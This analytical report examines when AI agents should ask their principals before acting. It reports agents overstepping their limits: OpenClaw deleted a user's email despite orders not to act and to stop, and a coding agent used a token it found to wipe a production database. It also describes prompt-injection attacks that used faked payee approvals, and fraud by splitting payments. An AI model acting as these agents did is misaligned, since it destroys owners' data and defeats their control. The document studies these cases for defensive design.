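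At Level 4, the instructions authorize documented payments to the approved payee, and nearly all the requests named that payee, so the results are not as bad as they look. Level 1 allows every payee, so a payment breaks no rule about recipients. At Level 5, the model is told to attempt the payment, so the results show whether the blocking program works but are weak evidence of how easily an attacker can fool a model.

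Uchibeke warns against pooling the restricted levels with Level 5. With direct access, Level 5 produced 38 times as many forbidden payments as Levels 2 to 4 combined, so it would dominate any overall figure. Comparing levels is also difficult because each attack belongs to only one level, so the low rate at Level 3 could come from stricter rules or weaker attacks.

At Levels 2 to 4, models with direct access paid an unapproved payee in 140 of 76,842 runs, mostly at Level 2. With the blocking program in place, this never happened in 69,297 runs. That result is expected, since the program is designed to block the same payments the study counted, but it does show that the program worked under pressure and that no attacker found a way around it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but he has published the data so that others can check the count.

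The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions at those levels, and one session produced 67 of them. This makes them poor evidence of how often agents in general would pay the wrong person.

In one group of attempts at Level 2, the attackers faked a message showing the bank's verification tool approving the payee. These attempts led to 111 of the 140 failures and fooled seven of the 14 models when the researcher replayed the whole conversation. The blocking program ignored the conversation and looked up the actual recipient, so the fake approval had no effect on it. The same approach would have protected Lobstar Wilde from its mistaken belief about what it had bought.

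The experiment also shows how little an allowlist checks. In 25,370 of the runs with the program in place, the agent paid an approved payee, although every request came from an attacker. Uchibeke didn't judge whether those payments had a legitimate purpose, and a payee list can't be used to determine that. The study included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't measure how often such a program would block payments the owner wants.

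### Splitting a payment

A limit on each payment encourages people to split large payments into small ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a series of valid transactions can exceed what the owner intended through repetition, splitting or timing, and that agents working together can spread payments across identities.

Cumulative budgets are the standard answer. AESP keeps daily, weekly and monthly spending totals. It also sets money aside as soon as it approves a payment, so that simultaneous requests can't all use the same remaining budget. If the agent delegates work to other agents, their spending also counts against its budget.

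Wang's sample policy allows 100 units per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. These limits cap losses, but if a unit is a dollar, someone could still take $2,000 in 20 payments over four days, provided the payee passed the other checks. AESP also budgets each token separately, with no combined limit, so an agent with the same limits in three tokens could spend up to three times as much.

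These limits are far looser than the design firm's threshold. With its 4% prior, the firm's agent should ask about a first crypto payment above roughly $56. A budget that covers all payees can't be that tight without interrupting ordinary business, but a separate running total for each new payee could be. If somebody split the $200 transfer into ten payments of $20, a $56 limit on the total would make the agent ask before the third payment.

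By then the agent has already sent $40, which asking can't recover. Strictly, it should compare the cost of asking with the money it has yet to send. If the third payment is the last, asking would save 72 cents on average, less than the $2 it costs. If seven more will follow, asking would save $5.76. A running total is useful because an agent often can't tell whether more payments will follow, and two quick payments to the same new address suggest that they will.

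A limit for each payee is also easy to avoid by using several addresses, which cost almost nothing to create, so the owner needs an overall budget as well.

### Buying a good record

A thief can earn the agent's trust before requesting a large payment, rather than splitting the payment into smaller ones. The thief does a few small jobs, invoices for them honestly, and waits until the agent treats the address as trustworthy. The thief then sends a large invoice for work that was never done.

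The formula for learning from approvals makes it possible to price this. With the design firm's prior, and with crypto payments that nobody can recover, the largest amount the agent would send without asking after n approvals and no refusals is

$2.22 × (25 + n).

Each approval therefore raises the limit by $2.22, whatever the size of the payment. After 100 approvals of one-cent payments, totaling $1, the limit rises from $56 to $278. An owner would probably notice 100 requests to approve a cent. But if the software counts completed payments instead of approved ones, the agent can build up the record by itself by sending small amounts without asking, since each counts as evidence that the next is safe. AESP's sixth check is an extreme case, because one completed payment of any size, to anyone, satisfies it permanently.

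Cumulative budgets don't solve this problem. A hundred tiny payments use almost none of the budget, and the $278 payment at the end fits within a daily limit of $500. The budget limits how much the thief can take at once, but a dollar sent to the thief counts against it the same as a dollar sent to an old supplier.

A better defense is to count only payments that the owner actually examined as history, and to count each approval only towards payments of about the same size or smaller. A $2,000 invoice from a payee with only $20 approvals would then start again at 4%. Asking about it would cost $2 and save $72 on average. The thief would have to get invoices of about $2,000 past the owner before the agent trusted another one. An honest contractor whose invoices grow would also cause more questions, but mostly about large payments, where asking costs little compared with the possible loss.

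An agent should give even less weight to records that come from other people. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that rank services by the payments they receive, treating each payment as an endorsement. The rankings depend on who paid, how much and how recently, but a thief with many addresses could still try to raise a service's rank by moving money between those addresses. Gong lists fake feedback, collusion and easily created identities among the risks to reputation systems, and cites research showing that many registrations in ERC-8004, a set of public registries for AI agents, were placeholders with no active agent behind them. A high rating from such a registry may be fabricated, so the agent should still treat the payee as new until its own principal has approved a payment.

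## Deleting data, and how to classify what can be undone

A deletion has no payee to check, so the agent has to go by what the principal said and by whether a usable copy will survive. In early 2026, two agents deleted the wrong things even though their instructions should have made them ask first.

### An inbox and a database

In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. Her instruction, quoted by the software blogger Willison, was to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact, or shorten, the conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost.

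The agent then began clearing old mail. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop three times in three minutes, while it ran commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called going straight from the test inbox to the full one a "rookie mistake".

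Yue may have lost very little. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes the agent deleting emails from her inbox. But users can restore deleted Gmail messages from the Trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If she used Gmail and the emails went to the Trash, she could probably have recovered them all, but none of these accounts reports how much she restored.

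Nothing in the agent's comments suggests it considered whether the mail was recoverable, but it should have asked either way. Suppose restoring everything took five minutes, worth $5 at the design firm's rate of $60 an hour. With a $2 question and a 90% catch rate, the agent should ask if the chance that Yue would refuse is above 44%. That chance was close to 100%, because she had already told the agent not to act.

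The other deletion was much more serious. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes it from the customer's side. Its author, Crane, founded PocketOS, which makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Some login details didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

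Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its rules banned guessing, and they also banned destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent wrote it afterwards and Lobstar Wilde's explanation of its own mistake was also unreliable.

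Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to pick up rental cars that had no booking on record, and he spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. On April 27, Railway's chief executive told him that the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as recovered "apparently in full".

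If the agent's explanation is right, it misjudged the amount at stake by mistaking a live business for test data. It also had no good reason to expect a recovery. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the programming interface took effect immediately, with no undo. Railway does keep off-site copies in case of disasters, but Crane quotes a warning in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". An agent that had read this should have set the recovery fraction r close to zero, even though the actual fraction turned out to be close to one.

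A full recovery can also be expensive. If two people at PocketOS each spent two working days on repairs, at $60 an hour, the recovery effort h alone would be $1,920, and the threshold would be 0.12%. This leaves out the rental firms' losses unless PocketOS has to compensate them or loses their business.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The same command would now be much easier to reverse, so an agent can't work out r from the command alone.

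### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes working out in advance how recoverable each action is and recording this where software can read it. The paper sorts actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
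| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone |

Exact restoration is possible only if somebody has saved the complete earlier state, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of every change might satisfy the first condition and still leave the principal unable to restore anything.

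Railway evidently had a copy of PocketOS's data, but Crane couldn't restore it himself, so the deletion was R3 at best. Given the documentation on backups, R4 would have been the sensible label beforehand. The same deletion through Railway's website would have been close to R1, since Crane could have undone it himself.

If Yue could restore her emails from the Trash, deleting them was also R1, and the suggested policy for R1 is to act and then notify. An agent that went by the class alone would have cleared her inbox against her explicit instruction and told her afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend the classes to be used alone. They treat permission and severity as separate questions, which the classes don't answer.

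The condition about outsiders matters most when an agent sends something. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but nothing can undo an outsider having read a file. The scheme therefore puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An operator can't lower that class. If the design firm's agent emails one client's unreleased designs to another client, r is zero once the second client opens them.

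*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions differently. It uses four classes and counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction repairs a wrong meeting time but can't undo a leak of designs, so the right class depends on what the email contained. Both schemes class deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible.

Some actions are hard to classify even when nobody else is involved. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor. Labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would be wrong for some of these cases.

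### Saving a copy first

An agent can sometimes change the class of a deletion by copying the data first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an operator can lower an action to R1 if the software saves the earlier state and confirms the save before the action runs. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class.

For the design firm's old project folder, a tested backup reduced the unrecovered loss D from $5,000 to $100. Suppose the agent can make an equally good copy for $1. At a 1% chance of refusal, the average costs are:

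| What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Deletes the folder | $50 |
| Asks, without making a copy | $7 |
| Makes a copy, then deletes the folder | $2 |

Copying is the cheapest choice when the chance of refusal is between about 0.02% and 2.2%. Above that, the agent should ask, and still make a copy if the owner agrees. If it couldn't make a copy, it would have to start asking at 0.04%. Spending $1 on a copy therefore lets it avoid nearly all the questions it would otherwise ask about low-risk deletions.

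The copy has to go somewhere other than the shared drive, because the owner wanted to free up space there. It also has to last long enough for someone to notice the mistake. If the agent discards it after 30 days and the client reopens the project after 60, the firm has still lost the folder. And if the owner wanted the files gone because a contract required their destruction, keeping a hidden copy could breach that contract.

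### Who checked the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. The protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to software, and each server is a program that offers a set of tools. Of the 536 tools, 333 fell in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. So more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are labeled irreversible.

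These labels are drafts that the authors prepared with AI assistance, and the study is their own preprint. Nobody independent has validated them. Sufi reviewed 150 labels and rated 148, but for 139 of those he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched those in the registry, the authors' collection of labels, for 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six.

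The 51% match rate understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every tool in the two rarest classes, R1 and R2. If each class's match rate held throughout, about 74% of all labels would match. But the disagreement is concentrated in R1, where it matters most because R1 is the only class of action with real effects that an agent may take without asking. Sufi agreed with one of the 31 R1 labels and put the other 30 tools in R2 or higher, where the agent would have to ask or use an approved budget.

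Many tools also come with hints from their developers, such as whether the tool only reads data or might destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could find. The classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, or about a quarter. For 20 tools, relying on the hints would let the agent act where the registry would make it ask, and for 41 it would do the reverse. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. The hints can't produce R2 because they don't cover compensation.

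An unfamiliar command gets R4 by default. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a general-purpose command for sending web requests, which a registry of named tools might not have included. Under this default, the agent would still have had to ask first, provided the check covered everything it ran in its terminal. The drawback is that an agent must also ask before running harmless unfamiliar commands.

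### Replaying old attacks

The paper then uses the classes to work out which actions in 2,158 recorded agent runs would have needed approval. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and came from two public test suites. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, while τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these it could be traced to a particular action.

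A simple rule requiring the agent to ask before it writes anything would have paused 18 of the 29 actions. Waghmare and Sufi's *session guard* would have paused all 29. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an allowlist. The 11 additional pauses all occur because the guard treats fetching a web page as a way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetching as ordinary reading, the guard paused only 18 actions.

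In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have paused 1,904 actions, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The overall increase is under 1% because 1,112 of those runs were customer-service tasks, in which the two rules triggered the same number of questions. In the other 97, the guard would have triggered 85 questions instead of 76, an increase of 12%. That increase came entirely from 21 runs in a simulated Slack workspace, where the number of questions rose from 34 to 47. All 11 extra attacks were also in the Slack tasks. An office that uses agents for that kind of work should therefore expect a bigger benefit than the overall figures suggest, and noticeably more interruptions.

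A pause stops an attack only if someone then refuses the action. 29 questions would stop about 17 attacks at the 59.6% catch rate from Yan's experiment, and about four at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's study.

### An undo that destroys someone else's work

Restoring the earlier state may not be a complete remedy, because other people may have changed things since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a text file and, in some cases, simulating a later edit by a second person. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

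| Later edit | Put back the saved file | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Nothing restored, later edit kept |

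Restoring the saved file always recovers the original but destroys any later edits. The two more careful methods protect those edits but sometimes leave the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

Git has a similar problem. It stores a project as a chain of saved versions called commits, and a common way to undo one is to move back one step from the latest. In the tests, this worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had added another after it, the command removed the colleague's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. The undo also failed when the agent had committed during a merge, because it didn't restore Git's record that a merge was under way. That contradicts the registry's R1 label for the commit tool.

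The agent created a table in an SQLite database, and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the user's row. The database was then identical to its state before the agent acted, so anyone who checked the undo by comparing the two states would have judged it perfect.

When the agent had instead changed an existing value, the researchers got a better result by saving the old value and restoring it only if nobody had changed it since. This preserved later changes to the same row and changes to other rows. SQLite's rollback command couldn't undo the agent's change, because that change had been committed before the tool returned its result.

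These were small, artificial tests in which the edits happened one after another, so they don't show how often undoing goes wrong in practice. They do show that the damage can happen in ordinary circumstances. For example, PocketOS was already running again on its old backup when Railway recovered the lost data. Writing the recovered database over the one in use would have erased any bookings made in the meantime.

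The agent should therefore assess an undo as a separate act, with its own chance that the owner would refuse and its own amount at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there's a 5% chance that the owner would refuse to have a file restored because a colleague has put ten hours of work, worth $600, into it since the agent changed it. Restoring the old version without asking would cost $30 on average, so it's worth asking a question that costs $2. If checking when the file last changed would show whether anyone has worked on it since, the agent should do that first.

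In the original decision, r therefore shrinks with time. A mistaken edit can nearly always be undone if somebody notices it within a minute, but a clean restoration may be impossible after a month of other people's changes. The agent has to average r over the likely times before somebody notices its mistake.

### Looking for the way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs before an agent acts. It searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action, and blocks the action if it can't find a good enough one.

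The search relies on a handwritten list of which tools can undo which, and under what conditions. It checks those conditions against the current state of the database, so it doesn't depend on the agent's description. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, and a step that leaves some loss, such as a rebooking fee, scores less. Using up something irreplaceable or causing an effect outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

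Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six language models in three industries. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, most models did worse, by as much as 0.24 points.

POLAR considers only recoverability, and in the retail results it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for. If a customer has clearly requested a return, the chance of refusal p is low, and the return should often go ahead even though it is hard to reverse. POLAR does not estimate p, and the version in the main test refused the action instead of asking about it. Another version asks for consent, but Kang and colleagues withhold its results because their archived figures conflict.

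Even the airline gains may not come from the search. In one test, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would have made a change. Scores still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A crude rule that stopped a weak model from changing bookings might have done just as well. The task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

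Unlike a fixed label, POLAR provides a specific recovery plan that a person can inspect before the action. But it doesn't try the plan out, and given the Git and SQLite results, a plan that looks sound could still fail or destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two methods could be combined, but nobody has tested this. A label could settle the easy cases, and the search could handle actions where the answer depends on the current state.

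### Turning classes into r and h

The classes provide only a ranking, but the escalation threshold needs numbers, so the values of r and h below are rough guesses for the design firm. They don't come from Waghmare and Sufi. The question cost and catch rate are the same as before, and D is again capped at the amount at stake.

| Class | r | h | Threshold if $50 is at stake | Threshold if $5,000 is at stake |
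|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No loss | $0 | Never ask | Never ask |
| R1 | 0.99 | $5 | 40% | 4.0% |
| R2 | 0.9 | $10 | 15% | 0.44% |
| R3 | 0.5 | $500 | 4.4% | 0.07% |
| R4 | 0 | $0 | 4.4% | 0.04% |

Permanently deleting something worth $50 has almost the same threshold as a restorable change to something worth $5,000. At a 3% chance of refusal, the agent should go ahead with both. The suggested policies would allow the $5,000 change but never let the agent delete the $50 item without asking. This is too strict for unique files of little value, such as a generated thumbnail that nobody will miss. The policies could also be too lax for an expensive R1 action if the agent has serious doubts about it.

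The conversion loses detail, however. A backup usually restores everything and occasionally nothing, but an r of 0.99 implies that the owner always gets back 99% of the value. R3 is even harder to summarize because it includes a deleted database that a hosting company can recover in three days, changes to passwords and access rights, and actions that take a service offline. The cost of an outage grows by the hour, so a single value of h could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An agent that knows which kind of action it is considering should use that knowledge instead of the class average.

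Replacing the labels with numbers also discards the reason for each label. If an action is R3 because only an administrator can reverse it, giving the owner administrator rights might make it R1. If it's R4 because no copy exists, the agent can make one. If both are recorded only as a low r, the agent can't tell which remedy to try.

The conversion works worst for disclosure. Setting r to zero is easy, but the formula then needs an amount, and the harm from leaked designs has little to do with what the files cost to make. The harm could range from nothing to the loss of the client's whole account. Some of it falls on the client, whose losses D doesn't count. An agent that entered the $50 it would take to redraw a sketch would conclude that it could send the sketch to anyone, even with a 4% chance of being wrong. When nobody can estimate the harm even roughly, R4's flat ban on acting alone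 is safer than a threshold calculated from a made-up amount.

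## What an interruption costs the principal

In the examples so far, each question costs the design firm's owner $2, which is two minutes at $60 an hour. That figure includes the owner's time to read the request, decide, and get back to earlier work, as well as the delay to the task. It also includes the effect of leaving the owner with less attention for later requests, which is the hardest part to price and may be the largest.

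### Where the two minutes go

In Yan's simulated day, people who ruled on all 18 actions spent an average of 142.1 seconds reading and deciding, or about eight seconds per action. Eight seconds of the owner's time is worth about 13 cents. Another group ruled on only ten actions, because a language model had already approved the other eight, and still spent 120.0 seconds. Removing 44% of the requests therefore saved only about 16% of the time. The task required all eight of the actions the model approved, so they were probably the easiest to approve. A designer who counts requests will overestimate how much time such a filter saves.

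Yan's participants had no other work to return to, so the eight seconds don't include the time it takes to resume interrupted work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that answering the requests defeats the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

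Suppose the owner needs 20 seconds to read and decide, and 100 seconds to get back into other work. Five separate questions cost $10. If the agent asks all five at once, the owner has to get back to work only once, and the total falls to $3.33, or 67 cents each. The threshold for asking about a $200 crypto transfer falls from 1.1% to 0.37%, so an agent that batches its questions should ask about more things.

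Batching questions also makes tasks wait longer. Buying a chair can wait until the afternoon, but a discounted fare may be gone by then. How much a delay matters also depends on whether the owner is around to answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, so the user was probably still at the screen. But the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes. If the agent stops to ask a question two minutes into a long job, an owner who has gone to lunch may come back to find almost nothing done. The agent should ask before the owner leaves, if it can, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

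### Where to check a long task

Horvitz's LookOut decided about one email at a time, but an agent on a long task has many points at which it could stop. Zhou and colleagues studied where it should stop. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. After a practice task, the participants checked the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this.

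The participants mostly followed the same pattern. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the first wrong step, and waited while the agent redid the rest. In five of the 40 runs, they missed an error.

The researchers then wrote a program that places checks so as to minimize the user's expected time. It starts from a point where the user knows that everything so far is correct, and considers each later step as a place for the next check. The expected time for each place has these parts:

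- the time to make the check;
- if all the steps since the last check are correct, the expected time to finish from there;
- if one is wrong, the time to inspect the steps up to the first error and redo the work from that step on, plus the expected time to finish from just before the error.

The program weights the outcomes by their probabilities and picks the place with the lowest total. It needs to know the expected time to finish from later points, so it works backwards from the end of the task. (It leaves out the time to explain a correction, because the user has to do that wherever the check is.)

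In the paper's example, a task has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Making a check, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If only the last step is left, the check takes one unit. The step is wrong 15% of the time, which adds two units and puts the user back where they were, since the redone step may fail too. The expected time is therefore

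(1 + 0.15 × 2) / 0.85 = 1.53 units.

With the last two steps left, checking after each takes 3.06 units on average, while a single check at the end takes 2.39. The program therefore skips the check between them. Continuing back to the start, it puts the first check after step 2 and the next after step 5. If the first check finds that step 2 was wrong, the next one moves to step 3. The same formula gives these totals:

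| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |
| After every step | 9.0 units |
| Only at the end | 9.7 units |

The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are both correct only 49% of the time, and an error there would spoil the three steps that follow.

In the test with 48 people, the program's checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. That saving is worth about 60 cents at the owner's hourly rate. The checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check took 38% less time than a single check at the end because there were fewer steps to review.

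The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The agents were simulated, with scripted mistakes, and every pair of runs in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks would only slow those down. The agent's own work took 78% of the time, while participants looked at a loading screen. Fewer checks would suit an owner who does something else in the meantime, because that owner loses less when the agent has to redo a step but has to get back into other work after every check.

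Simulations suggest that the number of checks matters more than their exact position. Randomly placed checks did almost as well as the program's schedule when their number was about right.

The program's main limitation for deciding when to escalate is that it counts every error as time spent redoing work, so it has no term for irreversible harm. Its checks also come after the steps they cover. If step 5 in the example were a $200 crypto transfer to a stranger's address, the owner would check the payment after the money had gone. With a 15% chance of error, the average loss would be $30. Zhou and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The owner would need to check a transfer like this before it is sent, and could check steps 3 and 4 at the same time.

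### How small questions weaken large ones

Approval fatigue appears in the threshold formula as a fall in the catch rate q. The fall in Anthropic's study of paid testers, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, raises the threshold for a $2,000 crypto transfer from 0.59% to 2%. An agent that put the chance of refusal at 1% would ask about the transfer early in the session but send it without asking later on, although the transfer would be just as risky. (Testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster or less careful to begin with, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall.)

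The formula treats the catch rate, q, as fixed, but the agent's own questions can lower it. Suppose the design firm's agent makes 50 payments in a week. Five are large and would cost $5,000 each if unauthorized, and 45 are small and would cost $60 each. Each payment has a 4% chance of being refused. With a $2 question and a 90% catch rate, the threshold for a small payment is 3.7%, so by the formula the agent should ask about all 50. The table compares this with asking only about the large ones.

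| What the agent asks about | Catch rate | Cost of questions | Loss on large payments | Loss on small payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 large payments | 90% | $10 | $100 | $108 | $218 |
| All 50, without fatigue | 90% | $100 | $100 | $11 | $211 |
| All 50, with fatigue | 60% | $100 | $400 | $43 | $543 |

Without fatigue, the 45 small questions save the owner $7 a week. If fatigue lowers the catch rate from 90% to 60%, each question costs the owner $2 in time and $7.39 in additional expected losses, mostly on the large payments. Even a drop to 89% would make the small questions a net loss.

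Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation with 125 proposed actions by a coding agent. In one version, the simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to rule on every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. When the agent asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions, that fell to 42%. These rates are high partly because the examples were deliberately hard. As Turan acknowledges, the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence of how fast real people tire.

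An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, when the agent asked about 88% of routine actions, the reviewer missed a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones 40% of the time. When the agent asked about only 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and caught the malicious action.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models fatigue differently, with a simulated reviewer who improves during a short warm-up and then declines. The simulation leaves out short-term recovery, which could matter a lot here because 50 questions in an hour are probably more tiring than ten a day for a week.

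Real people may also save their attention for requests that look serious. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If so, q would fall less for large payments than the example assumes. But this helps only when people can see that a request is serious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent execute any code in the script. And Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was clear from the text.

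### How often people approve without looking

People may overstate how carefully they read permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code could result from either careful or careless reading.

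Switching to automatic approval is clearer evidence that people find the questions too disruptive. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Part of the increase may be because people who dislike the agent stop using it before their 750th session. In Anthropic's later figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

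Experienced users kept supervising, however, and interrupted the agent in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That could work well for file edits, which the user can reverse, but watching doesn't help with a crypto transfer, which is final once it goes out.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports it examined (28%) and attributes it to the burden of answering hundreds of requests per session. That share is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, though the two figures cover different groups of users. The 80 reports can't establish how much risk automatic approval adds without data on how many trouble-free sessions also used it.

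Agents may need to ask about only a small number of their actions. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions taken by agents on its public API. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would ask roughly eight times per 1,000 actions. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 21% of the tools they examined as irreversible, but agents may use those tools much less often than the others.

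The 0.8% is a rough guide at best. Claude judged each action without seeing the whole task, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. An agent that mostly pays bills and sends emails would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. The figure also doesn't cover amounts, so it can't show how many of these actions would exceed a cost-weighted threshold.

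### Spending a fixed number of questions

The owner can protect their attention by limiting the number of questions per week. Suppose the limit is ten, and the week now also includes ten medium-sized payments that would each cost $500 if unauthorized. At a 4% chance of refusal and a 90% catch rate, a question about a large payment prevents $180 of expected loss, one about a medium payment $18, and one about a small payment $2.16. The agent should use five questions on the large payments and five on medium ones.

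The best question it has to leave out would have prevented $18 of loss. To be worth one of the ten places, a question about any other payment has to prevent at least as much, so the threshold becomes

p* = 18 / (qD).

For a small payment, this rises from 3.7% to 33%, so the agent should ask only if it has serious doubts.

On Monday, however, the agent doesn't know what will arrive by Friday. If it asks about payments as they arrive, small ones could use up all ten questions before a large one appears. It can avoid this by estimating the $18 from previous weeks and applying the higher threshold from the start. If it still runs out, it shouldn't send a $5,000 payment without asking, because the expected loss is $200 and an eleventh question is well worth its $2 cost. The limit should apply only to questions about small acts. For large ones, the agent should either exceed the limit or wait until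 the owner is available. A hold with a cancel button needs no answer, but the owner still has to notice it.

*Project Hermes* (2026), a system that checks health predictions from wearable devices by questioning the wearer, uses limits of this kind. It runs at most one check a day, asks at most five questions, and stops early if it is confident enough. The paper cites research showing that healthcare providers override 49% to 96% of alerts such as drug-interaction warnings. Many of those alerts may have been unnecessary, so the range doesn't show how many real dangers the providers missed.

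A question can also cover more than one step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests, which may mean they read plans more carefully or find more in them to disagree with. But a plan can include only what the agent already knows. An owner who approves "pay the contractor" before the agent has opened the invoice hasn't approved the payment address on it.

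The owner's answers could also prevent repeat questions. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the owner refuses a payment because the firm never pays contractors in crypto, the agent shouldn't ask again with a different wallet address.

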